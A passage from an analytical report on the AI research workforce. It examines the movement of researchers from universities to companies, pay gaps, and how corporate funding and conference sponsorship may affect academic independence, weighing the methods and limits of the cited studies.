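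Thompson has argued that a lack of compute held the field back for longer than Kaplan's emphasis on recent algorithms might suggest. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an MIT FutureTech post based on one of Thompson's talks, notes that researchers had many of AI's founding ideas in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the resources to carry them out. Both views can be right, since Kaplan was writing about the past few years at a company that already had enough chips to test its ideas.

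Researchers who lack chips can benefit from more efficient training methods only if those methods are public. Khandelwal and colleagues cut the Pythia training run from 41 days to 18 on the same four GPUs, using techniques that anyone could download.

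## Career records: movement of researchers between universities and firms

More than half of the researchers in Gelles and colleagues' survey said they would spend a larger budget on people first. Companies compete for the same people and can usually pay them more. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of AI researchers in the United States working outside universities rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Most of the people who leave universities are young, and many are probably students taking a first job, although famous professors who resign get most of the attention.

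### How researchers trace careers

The easiest way to track researchers' moves is to read the affiliations on their papers in date order. Someone who lists Stanford until 2014 and Google from 2015 has evidently moved. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and assigned each author the employer named on most of their papers in each year. They kept people whose records covered at least five years and ran to 2015 or later. Of the 60,701 who remained, 89 per cent had spent their whole recorded careers in academia, 3 per cent had spent them in industry, and 8 per cent (4,751 people) had moved from academia to industry.

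This method loses track of anyone who stops publishing. A professor who joins a company and never publishes again looks the same as one who retired, so 4,751 is probably too low. Studies that sample conference authors have a similar weakness. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, and Peking University has replaced Google at the top of its list of institutions. That change could mean that researchers left Google or that they submitted fewer papers.

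Akcigit and colleagues linked papers to American employment records. The US Census Bureau holds quarterly earnings data, collected through state unemployment insurance, for over 95 per cent of private-sector jobs. For each author, they searched the Bureau's files for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, then looked up the institution in the Bureau's register of employers. If several people matched, they chose the one whom that institution had employed within two years of the paper's publication. They matched 63 per cent of paper-author pairs, which gave them the job histories of about 42,000 people whose main field was AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision or mathematical optimisation.

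These records end in 2021, cover only the United States and leave out consulting fees and some doctoral stipends. "Industry" means any employer other than a university, college, business school or computer training school, so it includes hospitals and nonprofit institutes. A person counts as a researcher from their first paper onwards, even if they now write ordinary software. The 68 per cent therefore reflects where people with a background in AI research work, not exactly who does the research. Industry's share of AI papers in the same data rose only from 27 to 32 per cent.

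Departments can also report where their graduates went. The Computing Research Association collects this information from North American computing departments every year in its Taulbee Survey. The survey includes graduates who never publish again, but it records only their first job.

### Where new doctorates go

In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry. By 2020 it was almost 70 per cent, as Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in their *Science* article. Stanford HAI uses the Taulbee data to extend the series to 2024:

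| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The shares leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work. With these graduates included, industry's share fell from about 71 per cent in 2022 to 63 per cent in 2024.

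Industry's share rose over the long term because universities did not expand their hiring as the field grew. Universities hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2022 as in 2010, while companies hired more than three times as many.

Stanford HAI argues that the change since 2022 challenges the idea of a brain drain. It writes that all of the growth went to academia, which is a slight exaggeration, since its own figures show academia taking 66 of the 80 additional graduates. But industry's share has only returned to its 2017 level, which is still three times that of 2004. The number of graduates joining companies also barely changed between 2022 and 2024, so companies may have stopped expanding their intake rather than lost candidates to universities. The figures also don't separate professorships from temporary research posts, whose holders may join a company a few years later.

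Newer data on computing as a whole show no shift towards academia. In a fixed group of 63 departments, industry hired 60.4 per cent of American-awarded PhDs with known jobs in 2020 and 61.4 per cent in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. AI may differ from the rest of computing, but one good period for academic hiring is weak evidence that the earlier trend has ended. A survey of new graduates also does not cover established researchers.

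### Which academics leave

Jurowetzki and colleagues asked what made an academic likely to move. They used a Cox model, which estimates the chance that someone still in academia will leave at a given point in their career:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance of leaving, each x is a characteristic of the researcher, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic matters. Having a yes-or-no characteristic multiplies the chance by e^β. With only basic controls, having published a deep learning paper that year had a coefficient of 0.568, a factor of about 1.76. Adding citations, output and co-authors to the model reduced the coefficient to 0.177, a factor of about 1.19. Deep learning researchers were more likely to leave largely because their work was cited more. Doubling a researcher's total citations raised the chance of leaving by roughly 31 per cent.

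Researchers also tended to leave early in their careers, but the model does not reliably measure how strong this tendency is. Taken literally, its coefficient for seniority would make a move hundreds of thousands of times less likely with each additional year. A 2025 paper by Jurowetzki and other colleagues gives a more usable estimate, that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to join industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders quote this figure in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay first published in *Nature*. Because the two groups differ in both career length and citations, the figure does not show which matters more.

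Elite universities lost the most researchers to industry. A quarter of job moves from the top five universities in the Nature Index, a ranking based on natural science research, were to companies. After 2015, Google often hired more than a tenth of the researchers who left a leading university for a company. Moves between universities were still the most common. Some researchers went from companies to universities, but Jurowetzki and colleagues found a growing net flow from universities to companies.

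Professors leave much less often than new graduates, but each departure can affect many students. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 professors at North American universities who accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), they then examined the careers of former students, using data on 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 AI start-ups. After professors left, students from the affected universities founded fewer and weaker AI companies, which raised less early funding. The effect was strongest at the top ten universities, among founders with PhDs and in deep learning.

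Gofman and Jin conclude that teaching spreads knowledge of AI into the economy and that professors' departures interrupt this spread. The pattern among PhD founders fits their conclusion, because doctoral students work most closely with professors. However, companies also make their best offers to PhD graduates of top universities. If firms recruited students from the same departments that lost professors, some of those students may have taken jobs instead of founding companies, even if their education did not suffer.

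The 2026 departures extend beyond computer science. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article, cites a rough count by *The Atlantic* of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors between May and July. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning the Fields Medal. The dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing faculty to AI companies (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026). Nobody has yet compared these departures with the usual turnover at the same universities.

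### Pay and employers

Akcigit and colleagues measured the pay gap between industry and universities, which earlier studies had only mentioned. Between 2001 and 2021, researchers' pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. These figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, so the true gap is probably larger. More recently, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

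The gap is much smaller for ordinary researchers. Among men, average earnings between 2011 and 2021 were about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities. In the previous decade they were $120,000 and $99,000. Academic pay fell partly because the growing field contains more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less than professors.

About 2.2 per cent of academic AI researchers left for industry each year in the early 2010s, and by 2021 the rate was about 3.4 per cent. If the later rate lasted for ten years and nobody returned, about 29 per cent would leave (1 − 0.966¹⁰). Among researchers under 40, the annual rate rose from 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. However, the data include doctoral students with university jobs, so a graduate who takes a first job at a company counts as a departure, just as a professor who resigns does. A university that trains more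 students will record more departures of this kind even if no faculty leave.

After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer paper, young researchers moved more often to old, large firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The annual rate of such moves rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. Some of the increase may come from firms that turned 20 after 2017. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so a researcher who joined it in 2016 may count as joining a young firm and one who joined in 2019 as joining an old one. Reclassification alone would have lowered the rate for other employers, and that rate did not fall, so hiring did grow.

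Some economists suspect that large firms hire researchers partly to keep them away from rivals. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian call this "talent hoarding" in a working paper with a formal model and an empirical test. A sceptical article from the International Center for Law & Economics cites Ronald Coase's remark that economists who do not understand a business practice tend to explain it as monopoly.

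### Publishing and patenting after a move

Akcigit and colleagues compared the output of researchers who left a university for industry with that of researchers who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison is fairer than one with people who stayed. The study covered moves between 2004 and 2018 and matched researchers by age, field and period of move. Akcigit and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design and measured changes from the year before the move. The two groups had followed similar paths until then.

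Three years after the move, researchers who had joined industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. This was a fall of one-third, which implies that roughly 60 per cent still published, compared with about 90 per cent before. They wrote about 65 per cent fewer papers than they would otherwise have done (the coefficient was −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−1.04 ≈ 0.35). Their patents rose by 530 per cent from a low base. Their earnings rose by 63 per cent, compared with a corresponding gain of 23 per cent among scientists in all fields.

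Akcigit and colleagues interpret this as a shift from open science towards proprietary innovation. A patent publishes an invention but lets the owner stop others from using it, which was Nelson's concern. The fall in papers is harder to interpret because the data include students, and a graduate who leaves to build ordinary products will stop publishing without any company having kept their research secret. Akcigit and colleagues also did not count released code or models, through which a company researcher may contribute to the commons without writing a paper.

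Jurowetzki and colleagues used citations to measure how moving to industry affected academics' influence. They matched each academic who moved with a similar one who stayed, based on field, output, citations and gender, and gave the one who stayed an imaginary moving date. Those who moved gained influence at first, but the gain shrank the longer they remained in industry. The initial gain fits the citation advantage of company papers. The measured decline may be too small, since people who stopped publishing soon after moving could drop out of the sample. The 2025 follow-up paper found that academics who moved to industry also produced less novel work.

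Companies have a financial reason to let their researchers publish. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than similar jobs that forbid it. However, the firms offering millions of dollars can easily afford the higher salaries.

### Whether the movement harms the commons

Schneier and Sanders argue that universities provide curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of companies, and that both suffer when firms hire away the most promising people. They also reject the idea behind the largest salaries, that one exceptional person can replace a team, citing studies in which larger teams produce more influential papers. They recommend that universities refuse to compete with firms on pay, and instead raise the pay of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, limit the growth of star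 professors' salaries, reward public service and protect staff from corporate and political pressure.

The career data support part of this plan. Ordinary universities cannot close a pay gap of $1.5 million, but most of those who leave are young, and the gap for a typical researcher is tens of thousands of dollars. Higher pay for junior researchers would reach the people most likely to leave. It would not keep those who leave for better research resources. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because she needed its data, compute and budget for safety research, according to 爱范儿.

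Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier are more concerned with the ability to govern AI. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, they describe a "Silicon Tower" where expertise is becoming concentrated. Researchers inside the labs use models months ahead of those available to the public. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day that the median researcher works. Chandar and Frazier warn that if professors and students keep moving to the labs, society may lack the independent experts it needs to govern what the labs build. Their argument also implies that if the most important knowledge exists only within the companies, experts who decline to join may know too little to use their independence well.

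Departures may also reduce the supply of open models. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, says the flow of talent to laboratories with closed models weakens the West's ability to compete in open-source AI (张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of a story in The Information). Sanmi Koyejo, who left Stanford for Meta in July 2026, had supervised a student who developed the open model Marin 32B.

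Companies have long let professors keep a part-time university post so that they can keep teaching and supervising students. In 2017–21, 11.5 per cent of academic AI researchers held more than one job, up from 9.9 per cent in 2001–16, and the true figure is higher because the records leave out consulting. Some professors told Fortune (2025) that they had seen no change in how often companies and universities agreed on dual appointments, but Bari, of New York University, said they had declined because companies now offered millions of dollars for full-time work. A dual appointment protects teaching better than it protects independence, because the professor still works for a company whose products they might otherwise criticise.

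Researchers can also return to universities. About 70 per cent of those who moved in Akcigit and colleagues' data were still in industry five years later, though some of the other 30 per cent may have moved abroad or stopped working. Returning researchers would bring knowledge that universities cannot develop on their own, so companies could train people for the commons. The Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez describes this as the ideal cycle but expects most colleagues now on leave at AI labs to stay there. He told The Information that it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

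Another argument is that high salaries attract more students, who replace those who leave. Interest in doctorates has grown. Across the Taulbee Survey's fixed group of departments, applications to computing doctoral programmes rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, although one person may apply to several universities. Departments awarded 51 per cent more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020. Despite this interest, new doctoral enrolment in computer science fell by 15 per cent in 2025, and new bachelor's and master's enrolment also fell, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons. Universities also need professors to supervise additional students.

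Demand for AI expertise has also created some academic jobs. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reports strong demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, in an otherwise bleak market for humanities scholars. These philosophers can examine companies' AI systems from outside, but they will not replace the people who can train a large model.

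## Funding records and the independence of university researchers

Besides hiring researchers away, companies can affect university research by offering professors grants and free computing time, giving doctoral students fellowships and internships, and sponsoring the conferences where researchers present their results. Critics worry that people who depend on this support will be less willing to examine companies' products or find fault with them. Several groups have counted such ties, using the acknowledgements in papers and the CVs on researchers' websites, and found that they are common, but it is much harder to show that the support has changed anyone's work.

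### How money could matter without instructions

Suppose a professor studies software that ranks job applicants. A company that sells such software funds two of her doctoral students and lets her inspect its code. Her independence could suffer even though nobody at the company tells her what to conclude.

A researcher who studies software for employers may, after receiving a company's grant, choose questions the company is likely to support, such as how to measure bias more accurately, and drop the question of whether employers should use the software at all. Showing this would require comparing her topics before and after the grant with those of similar researchers whom the company turned down. Comparing funded with unfunded researchers would not be enough, because the company may have picked her for the topics she already studied.

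A company that gives university researchers access to its code and data can withdraw that access. Contracts that let the company limit or review their work would be evidence of pressure on them, and so would cases in which companies ended access after unwelcome findings. But one such case might deter many other researchers without this appearing in any record.

A company-funded researcher may hope for another grant, and her students may want jobs at the company. If these hopes soften her criticism, it should become sharper once she has nothing more to expect, for instance after the grant programme closes. She may also find faults but describe them mildly. Comparing the conclusions of company-funded and independent researchers who examined the same product could reveal this, as could comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously.

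A field's published research can shift in companies' favour without any researcher changing their mind. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* that a company may support scientists whose existing topics and methods tend to yield findings it likes. Those scientists then publish more.

### What acknowledgements show

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Max Gnewuch and three colleagues examined company funding across 49,811 papers published between 2018 and 2022. The papers come from ten conferences, two for each of five fields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and data mining. They left out NeurIPS because they could not match it in Scopus, the database they used.

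Scopus takes the names of funders mainly from acknowledgements. One member of the team manually checked the funder names that appeared often, and marked a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Software then searched the rarer names for variants of the 216 companies found this way. "Industry" here therefore covers more companies than "Big Tech", the term used in the title.

Industry-funded papers rose from 0.6 per cent of the total in 1998 to 4 per cent in 2016 and 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Over the last five years of the period, companies funded 10 per cent of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent, while the other 39 per cent named no funder. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that the share fell after 2020 because firms moved from conferences to preprints and their own websites. The study can't confirm this, and it does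 not show that companies gave universities less money.

| | Industry-funded | Other funding | No funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2018–22 | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h5-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| Share "highly cited" | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Average age of works cited (years) | 4.79 | 4.92 | 5.08 |

The most quoted result is that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 and 2 per cent in the other two groups. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. The industry-funded group had an h5-index of 570 and 4,801 papers, which gives about 12 per cent.

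This makes the comparison uneven, because an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count and a publicly funded one needed 893. The method also favours small groups, because *h* grows roughly with the square root of a group's total citations. The group with other funding has 5.2 times as many papers. If both groups had the same average number of citations per paper, its *h* would be only about 2.3 times as large, and its percentage would be about 2.3 times smaller. The actual percentages differ by a factor of 3.3, so much of the gap comes from the difference in size.

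The medians are better evidence. The median industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding, but funding explains little of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and interpret it as 13.3 per cent of the variance. If the figure is an ordinary correlation, the share of variance is its square, which is less than 2 per cent.

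They also devised a Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations a group receives with what its size would predict:

ratio = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

A group's citation ratio is its share of citations divided by its share of papers. A group that wrote 10 per cent of the papers and received 15 per cent of the citations would have a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means there is no preference for citing the group's papers. The ratio for industry-funded papers has risen since 2019 and passed 1 in 2021. One likely reason is that companies publish tools that many researchers need, such as Meta's PyTorch, software for building neural networks.

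The title also mentions "greater insularity", meaning that industry-funded papers cite one another. To measure this, Gnewuch and colleagues calculated the share of industry-funded papers' references that went to other industry-funded papers. They then subtracted the average share of references to industry-funded papers across three groups: papers with industry funding, with other funding, and with none. The difference was 2 percentage points. Because the average includes the industry-funded group itself, the gap from the other two groups is about 3 points, which is still small. Papers in each of the other two groups cited their own group more disproportionately, so by this measure industry-funded research was the least insular of the three.

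Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work. The average age of their references was 4.79 years, about seven weeks less than for papers with other funding and three and a half months less than for papers that named no funder. With so many papers, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a gap of a few weeks is little evidence that industry-funded researchers view older work differently.

### Ties on professors' and students' CVs

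A paper's acknowledgements cover only that paper. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked at careers instead, searching the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. A professor counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

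The percentages below leave out professors for whom they found too little information.

| Professors | Total | Had a grant or award from one of the companies | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Working on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The figure of 97 per cent is based on 33 people, and it would be 65 per cent if none of the 16 professors with missing information had a tie. "Any financial tie" also includes doctoral fellowships, internships and consulting at any point in a career, so a summer job twenty years ago counts the same as a large current grant.

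Abdalla and Abdalla are most concerned about ethics researchers, but those researchers were no more likely than other AI professors to have had a company grant or award. In these data, companies appear to fund AI professors in general rather than single out people who study the harms of AI.

All four departments are among the best in North America, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against extending the results to all academics. Mohamed Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues later studied a broader sample in *The Elephant in the Room* (2023). They picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language processing, which gave them 681 people. Among professors with information online, 66 per cent had received company funding at some time. The figure was 72 per cent in the United States, 69 per cent in China and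 38 per cent in Europe.

Students had even more ties to industry. Of those with information online, 74 per cent had won a company scholarship or worked as a company intern. Among European students the figure was 65 per cent, far higher than among European professors. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger Europeans may be growing more dependent on industry, though a single conference can't establish a trend. Internships are also more common than grants, so the figures for students and professors are not quite comparable.

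Researchers searched 78,187 language-processing papers published since 1965 for authors from the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with such an author rose from 5 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2022. At EMNLP, a leading conference in the field, it rose from 3 per cent to about a quarter in roughly a decade. The list leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

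These percentages are much higher than the 11 per cent of language-processing papers that Gnewuch and colleagues found to be industry-funded. The figures are compatible, since a professor may have had one Google award in 2016 and acknowledged public grants on every paper since. They answer different questions. Acknowledgements show who paid for a piece of work, while CVs show how many researchers have ever had reason to be grateful to a company. (The studies also share authors, so they are not fully independent of one another. Jan Philip Wahle and Terry Ruas worked on both the language-processing study and the count of acknowledgements.)

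### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' support for universities resembles that of the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with public health experts. They set up a research council, which by 1986 boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

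Most of the tobacco industry's research funding went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers, rather than scientists, usually decided what to fund. They refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for projects that might put the blame elsewhere, such as on keeping pet birds. Much of the funded science was good, but the industry used it to improve its image, encourage doubt and find sympathetic experts who could testify for it.

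Abdalla and Abdalla see similar aims in how the technology companies behaved. As public opinion turned against these companies in the later 2010s, they began funding research centres and partnerships on responsible AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge one large gap in the comparison. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because litigation forced the release of internal documents, but no comparable archive exists for AI. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research. They also grant that most people think these companies have done more good than harm, and that an algorithm's harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer.

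Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla had a further reason for comparing Big Tech with Big Tobacco in "The Grey Hoodie Project". Early readers had dismissed the idea that funding could sway research, and took the argument more seriously when it began with an industry they already distrusted. Starting with tobacco may be persuasive, but that doesn't make it evidence. The tobacco case shows that diffuse funding can mislead the public for decades while most of the scientists involved act in good faith, but it can't show how often this happens in AI. Mohamed Abdalla himself has a financial tie by the paper's definition, because he had been an intern at Google and was partly funded by the Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

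### Money that leaves no trace

Company support often goes unrecorded. To measure how much, Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether each author had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had collaborated with them, within the period the journal's rules cover (three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*).

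About 49 per cent of the papers had at least one author with a tie to industry, but only 20 per cent showed any such link in their affiliations, declarations or acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had an author with a tie. Among papers with an academic editor, 35 per cent had an editor with a recent link to a company, and none of the published papers mentioned it.

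Even these figures are probably too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could compare public records with CVs for editors, and found that published acknowledgements and lists of awards showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Unrestricted gifts, shares and consulting can go completely undetected.

The sample covers general science journals rather than AI conferences, where reporting habits may differ, so multiplying the AI figures by seven would not be justified. The AI counts probably still miss several kinds of support. Free computing time may go unmentioned, and a professor with a part-time post at Google has no grant to acknowledge. A paper written entirely by company staff may also name no funder, because the company pays through salaries. Such papers would then count as unfunded, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

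### Whether the money changes the research

The high citation counts of industry-funded papers could mean that company support improves research, or that companies choose researchers who would have been highly cited anyway. Companies have reason to fund people with good records at famous departments. Gnewuch and colleagues did not compare researchers who had similar records before the funding, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Comparing winners of a company award with applicants who narrowly missed it would be a better test, but companies seldom publish the names of those they reject.

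Citations are also a poor test of independence, because a researcher could produce excellent, widely used work while avoiding every question that might embarrass a sponsor, or take company money and still criticise the company fiercely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used a better test by looking at research subjects. They found company ties unusually common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This is what one would expect if companies steered attention towards users' choices and away from product design. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to people who were already interested in those subjects.

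Evidence that funding affects research is much stronger in medicine, because many trials test similar drugs and researchers can compare results by sponsor. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews showing that company-sponsored trials are more likely to favour the sponsor's product. The methods of these trials are often sound, and the bias comes from which results get published and how researchers interpret them. Two studies of medical societies' annual meetings found that every industry-sponsored contribution favoured its sponsor.

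None of the AI studies above makes this kind of comparison, which would require several teams, some with company money and some without, to evaluate the same system for the same fault. Without one, the argument that funding has biased AI research relies mainly on analogy with other industries, and there is very little support for the claim that the funding is harmless.

### The case for company funding

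Defenders of industry funding say it produces more research. Abdalla and colleagues cite studies, mostly from outside AI, that link industry funding of universities to more publications and patents. Like the citation figures, these results may partly reflect companies choosing to fund productive researchers. Abdalla and colleagues also credit industry with drawing attention to practical problems of scale and robustness, and with paying for conferences.

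A stronger argument for working with companies is that researchers need access to their systems. Companies protect these systems as trade secrets, so an academic who refuses to deal with a company may be unable to study its systems. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that this forces well-meaning researchers into conflicts of interest. They propose a law requiring companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics.

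In response to early readers of their paper who said that peer review protects against bias, Abdalla and Abdalla argue that medicine and public health also have peer review, and that scientists in those fields still do not consider it a sufficient safeguard. Google has itself argued that funding matters. When an advocacy group criticised its payments to academics, the company pointed out that Oracle, a rival, was funding the group.

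Abdalla and colleagues note that governments and armies can also influence research, though their study does not examine this influence. A professor who replaces a Google grant with a defence contract may not become more independent. Having several funders probably protects a researcher better than having one disinterested funder. The field of AI still has many funders, and public and non-profit bodies funded five times as many of the conference papers as companies did.

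The disagreement is narrower than the tobacco comparison suggests. Abdalla and Abdalla think company money is probably acceptable for technical problems. They want strict financial independence for people who study the effects of technology on society, and suggest housing AI ethics research outside computer science departments so that it can have stricter rules. But the two kinds of research are hard to separate. For example, research on how to measure a model's errors is technical, but a regulator may use the results to decide whether the model can be sold.

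### Disclosure, sponsorship and the dispute at FAccT

Companies have sponsored AI conferences for years. Abdalla and Abdalla found that at least two of the 14 companies they studied were top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS every year from 2015, and later more than five were. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at one of these companies. The organisers of the other workshop ran AI divisions at large banks.

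The issue has caused the most trouble at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a venue for research on the harm that algorithms can do. Its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI, as well as charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. In a survey for *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer et al., 2022), one respondent objected to researchers from large technology companies holding key positions in the conference. Another feared that companies would adopt fairness research in ways that gave harmful systems false legitimacy.

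A 2021 paper intensified these worries. A team at Northeastern University had examined the hiring software of a company called Pymetrics and found that it met the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment law. Under this rule, the selection rate for any group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects half of the male applicants, for example, it should select at least 40 per cent of the women.

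Pymetrics had paid for the research and limited its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked there. The paper disclosed all this and said that the company had not altered the methods or results. But FAccT's reviewers do not see authors' names, and in 2021 the conference did not require full funding disclosures at the review stage, so the reviewers may not have known of the company's involvement. The lead author also sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its product as independently audited.

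Young and colleagues doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. Nobody can check this from a single favourable result, which is why medical researchers worry about selective publication. In the team's defence, the company let them read source code that outsiders would not normally see. The stronger objection is that an advertisement mentioning an independent audit may suggest that the software picks good employees and treats people with disabilities fairly, although passing the four-fifths rule does not show either.

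In 2022, FAccT asked for more detailed funding disclosures, with an optional section on the funder's role at each stage of the work. Young and colleagues welcomed this but wanted the ACM, the computing society behind the conference, to build a public registry of funding for laboratories and departments as well as individuals. Many researchers, especially students, do not know where their laboratory's money comes from. Abdalla and Abdalla proposed that all researchers post their complete funding history online, but they doubt that disclosure is enough, since it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. They favour separating companies from research on the social effects of their products.

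Views within FAccT on corporate funding are divided. At a meeting during the 2025 conference, a member who criticised the conference's corporate funding received a standing ovation. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports a later anonymous online poll in which 128 people voted on 59 statements, most of them written by participants. They reached no consensus on how much company money the conference should accept. Only 3 per cent agreed with a proposal to reduce its reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, while 72 per cent disagreed.

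The poll's respondents were self-selected and made up about 6.5 per cent of the conference's Slack members, so it can't establish what the community thinks. It does show that applause in a room may exaggerate agreement, and that members value sponsorship for helping people attend who could not otherwise afford to. Dudy and colleagues acknowledge that Google provided free computing time for their own study.

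The AI Index, which publishes statistics on industry's role in AI, has Google and OpenAI among its backers, and some of its authors work at AI companies, as Quartz reported. The 2026 edition still includes findings unflattering to the industry. It estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 produced 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and cites a calculation that AI has added almost nothing to American productivity growth. Readers can also check many of its counts against public databases. Any influence from its partners would more likely affect the choice of what to measure, such as the prominent use of a list of notable models whose rules favour expensive systems.

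## Text analysis: who sets the research agenda

Grants are only one way companies could influence what academics study. A researcher who has never taken company money may still choose a topic because a firm released a useful model or because its latest result excited colleagues. Researchers have looked for this wider influence by analysing the text of papers. Some use topic models, which group words that often occur together into subjects, and diversity indices, which measure how evenly papers cover those subjects. Others read papers and label the aims and values that authors state. The results suggest that AI research stopped broadening around 2017 and that company papers cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers. They don't show whether companies caused the broadening to stop.

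### Ways to steer a field

An idea can spread because it suits the hardware and software researchers already have, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker (2020) named this effect the "hardware lottery."

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks, the kind that AlexNet later made famous, but few people took deep networks seriously for another two decades. Training is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, which is slow on ordinary processors (CPUs) because they work through instructions one at a time. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

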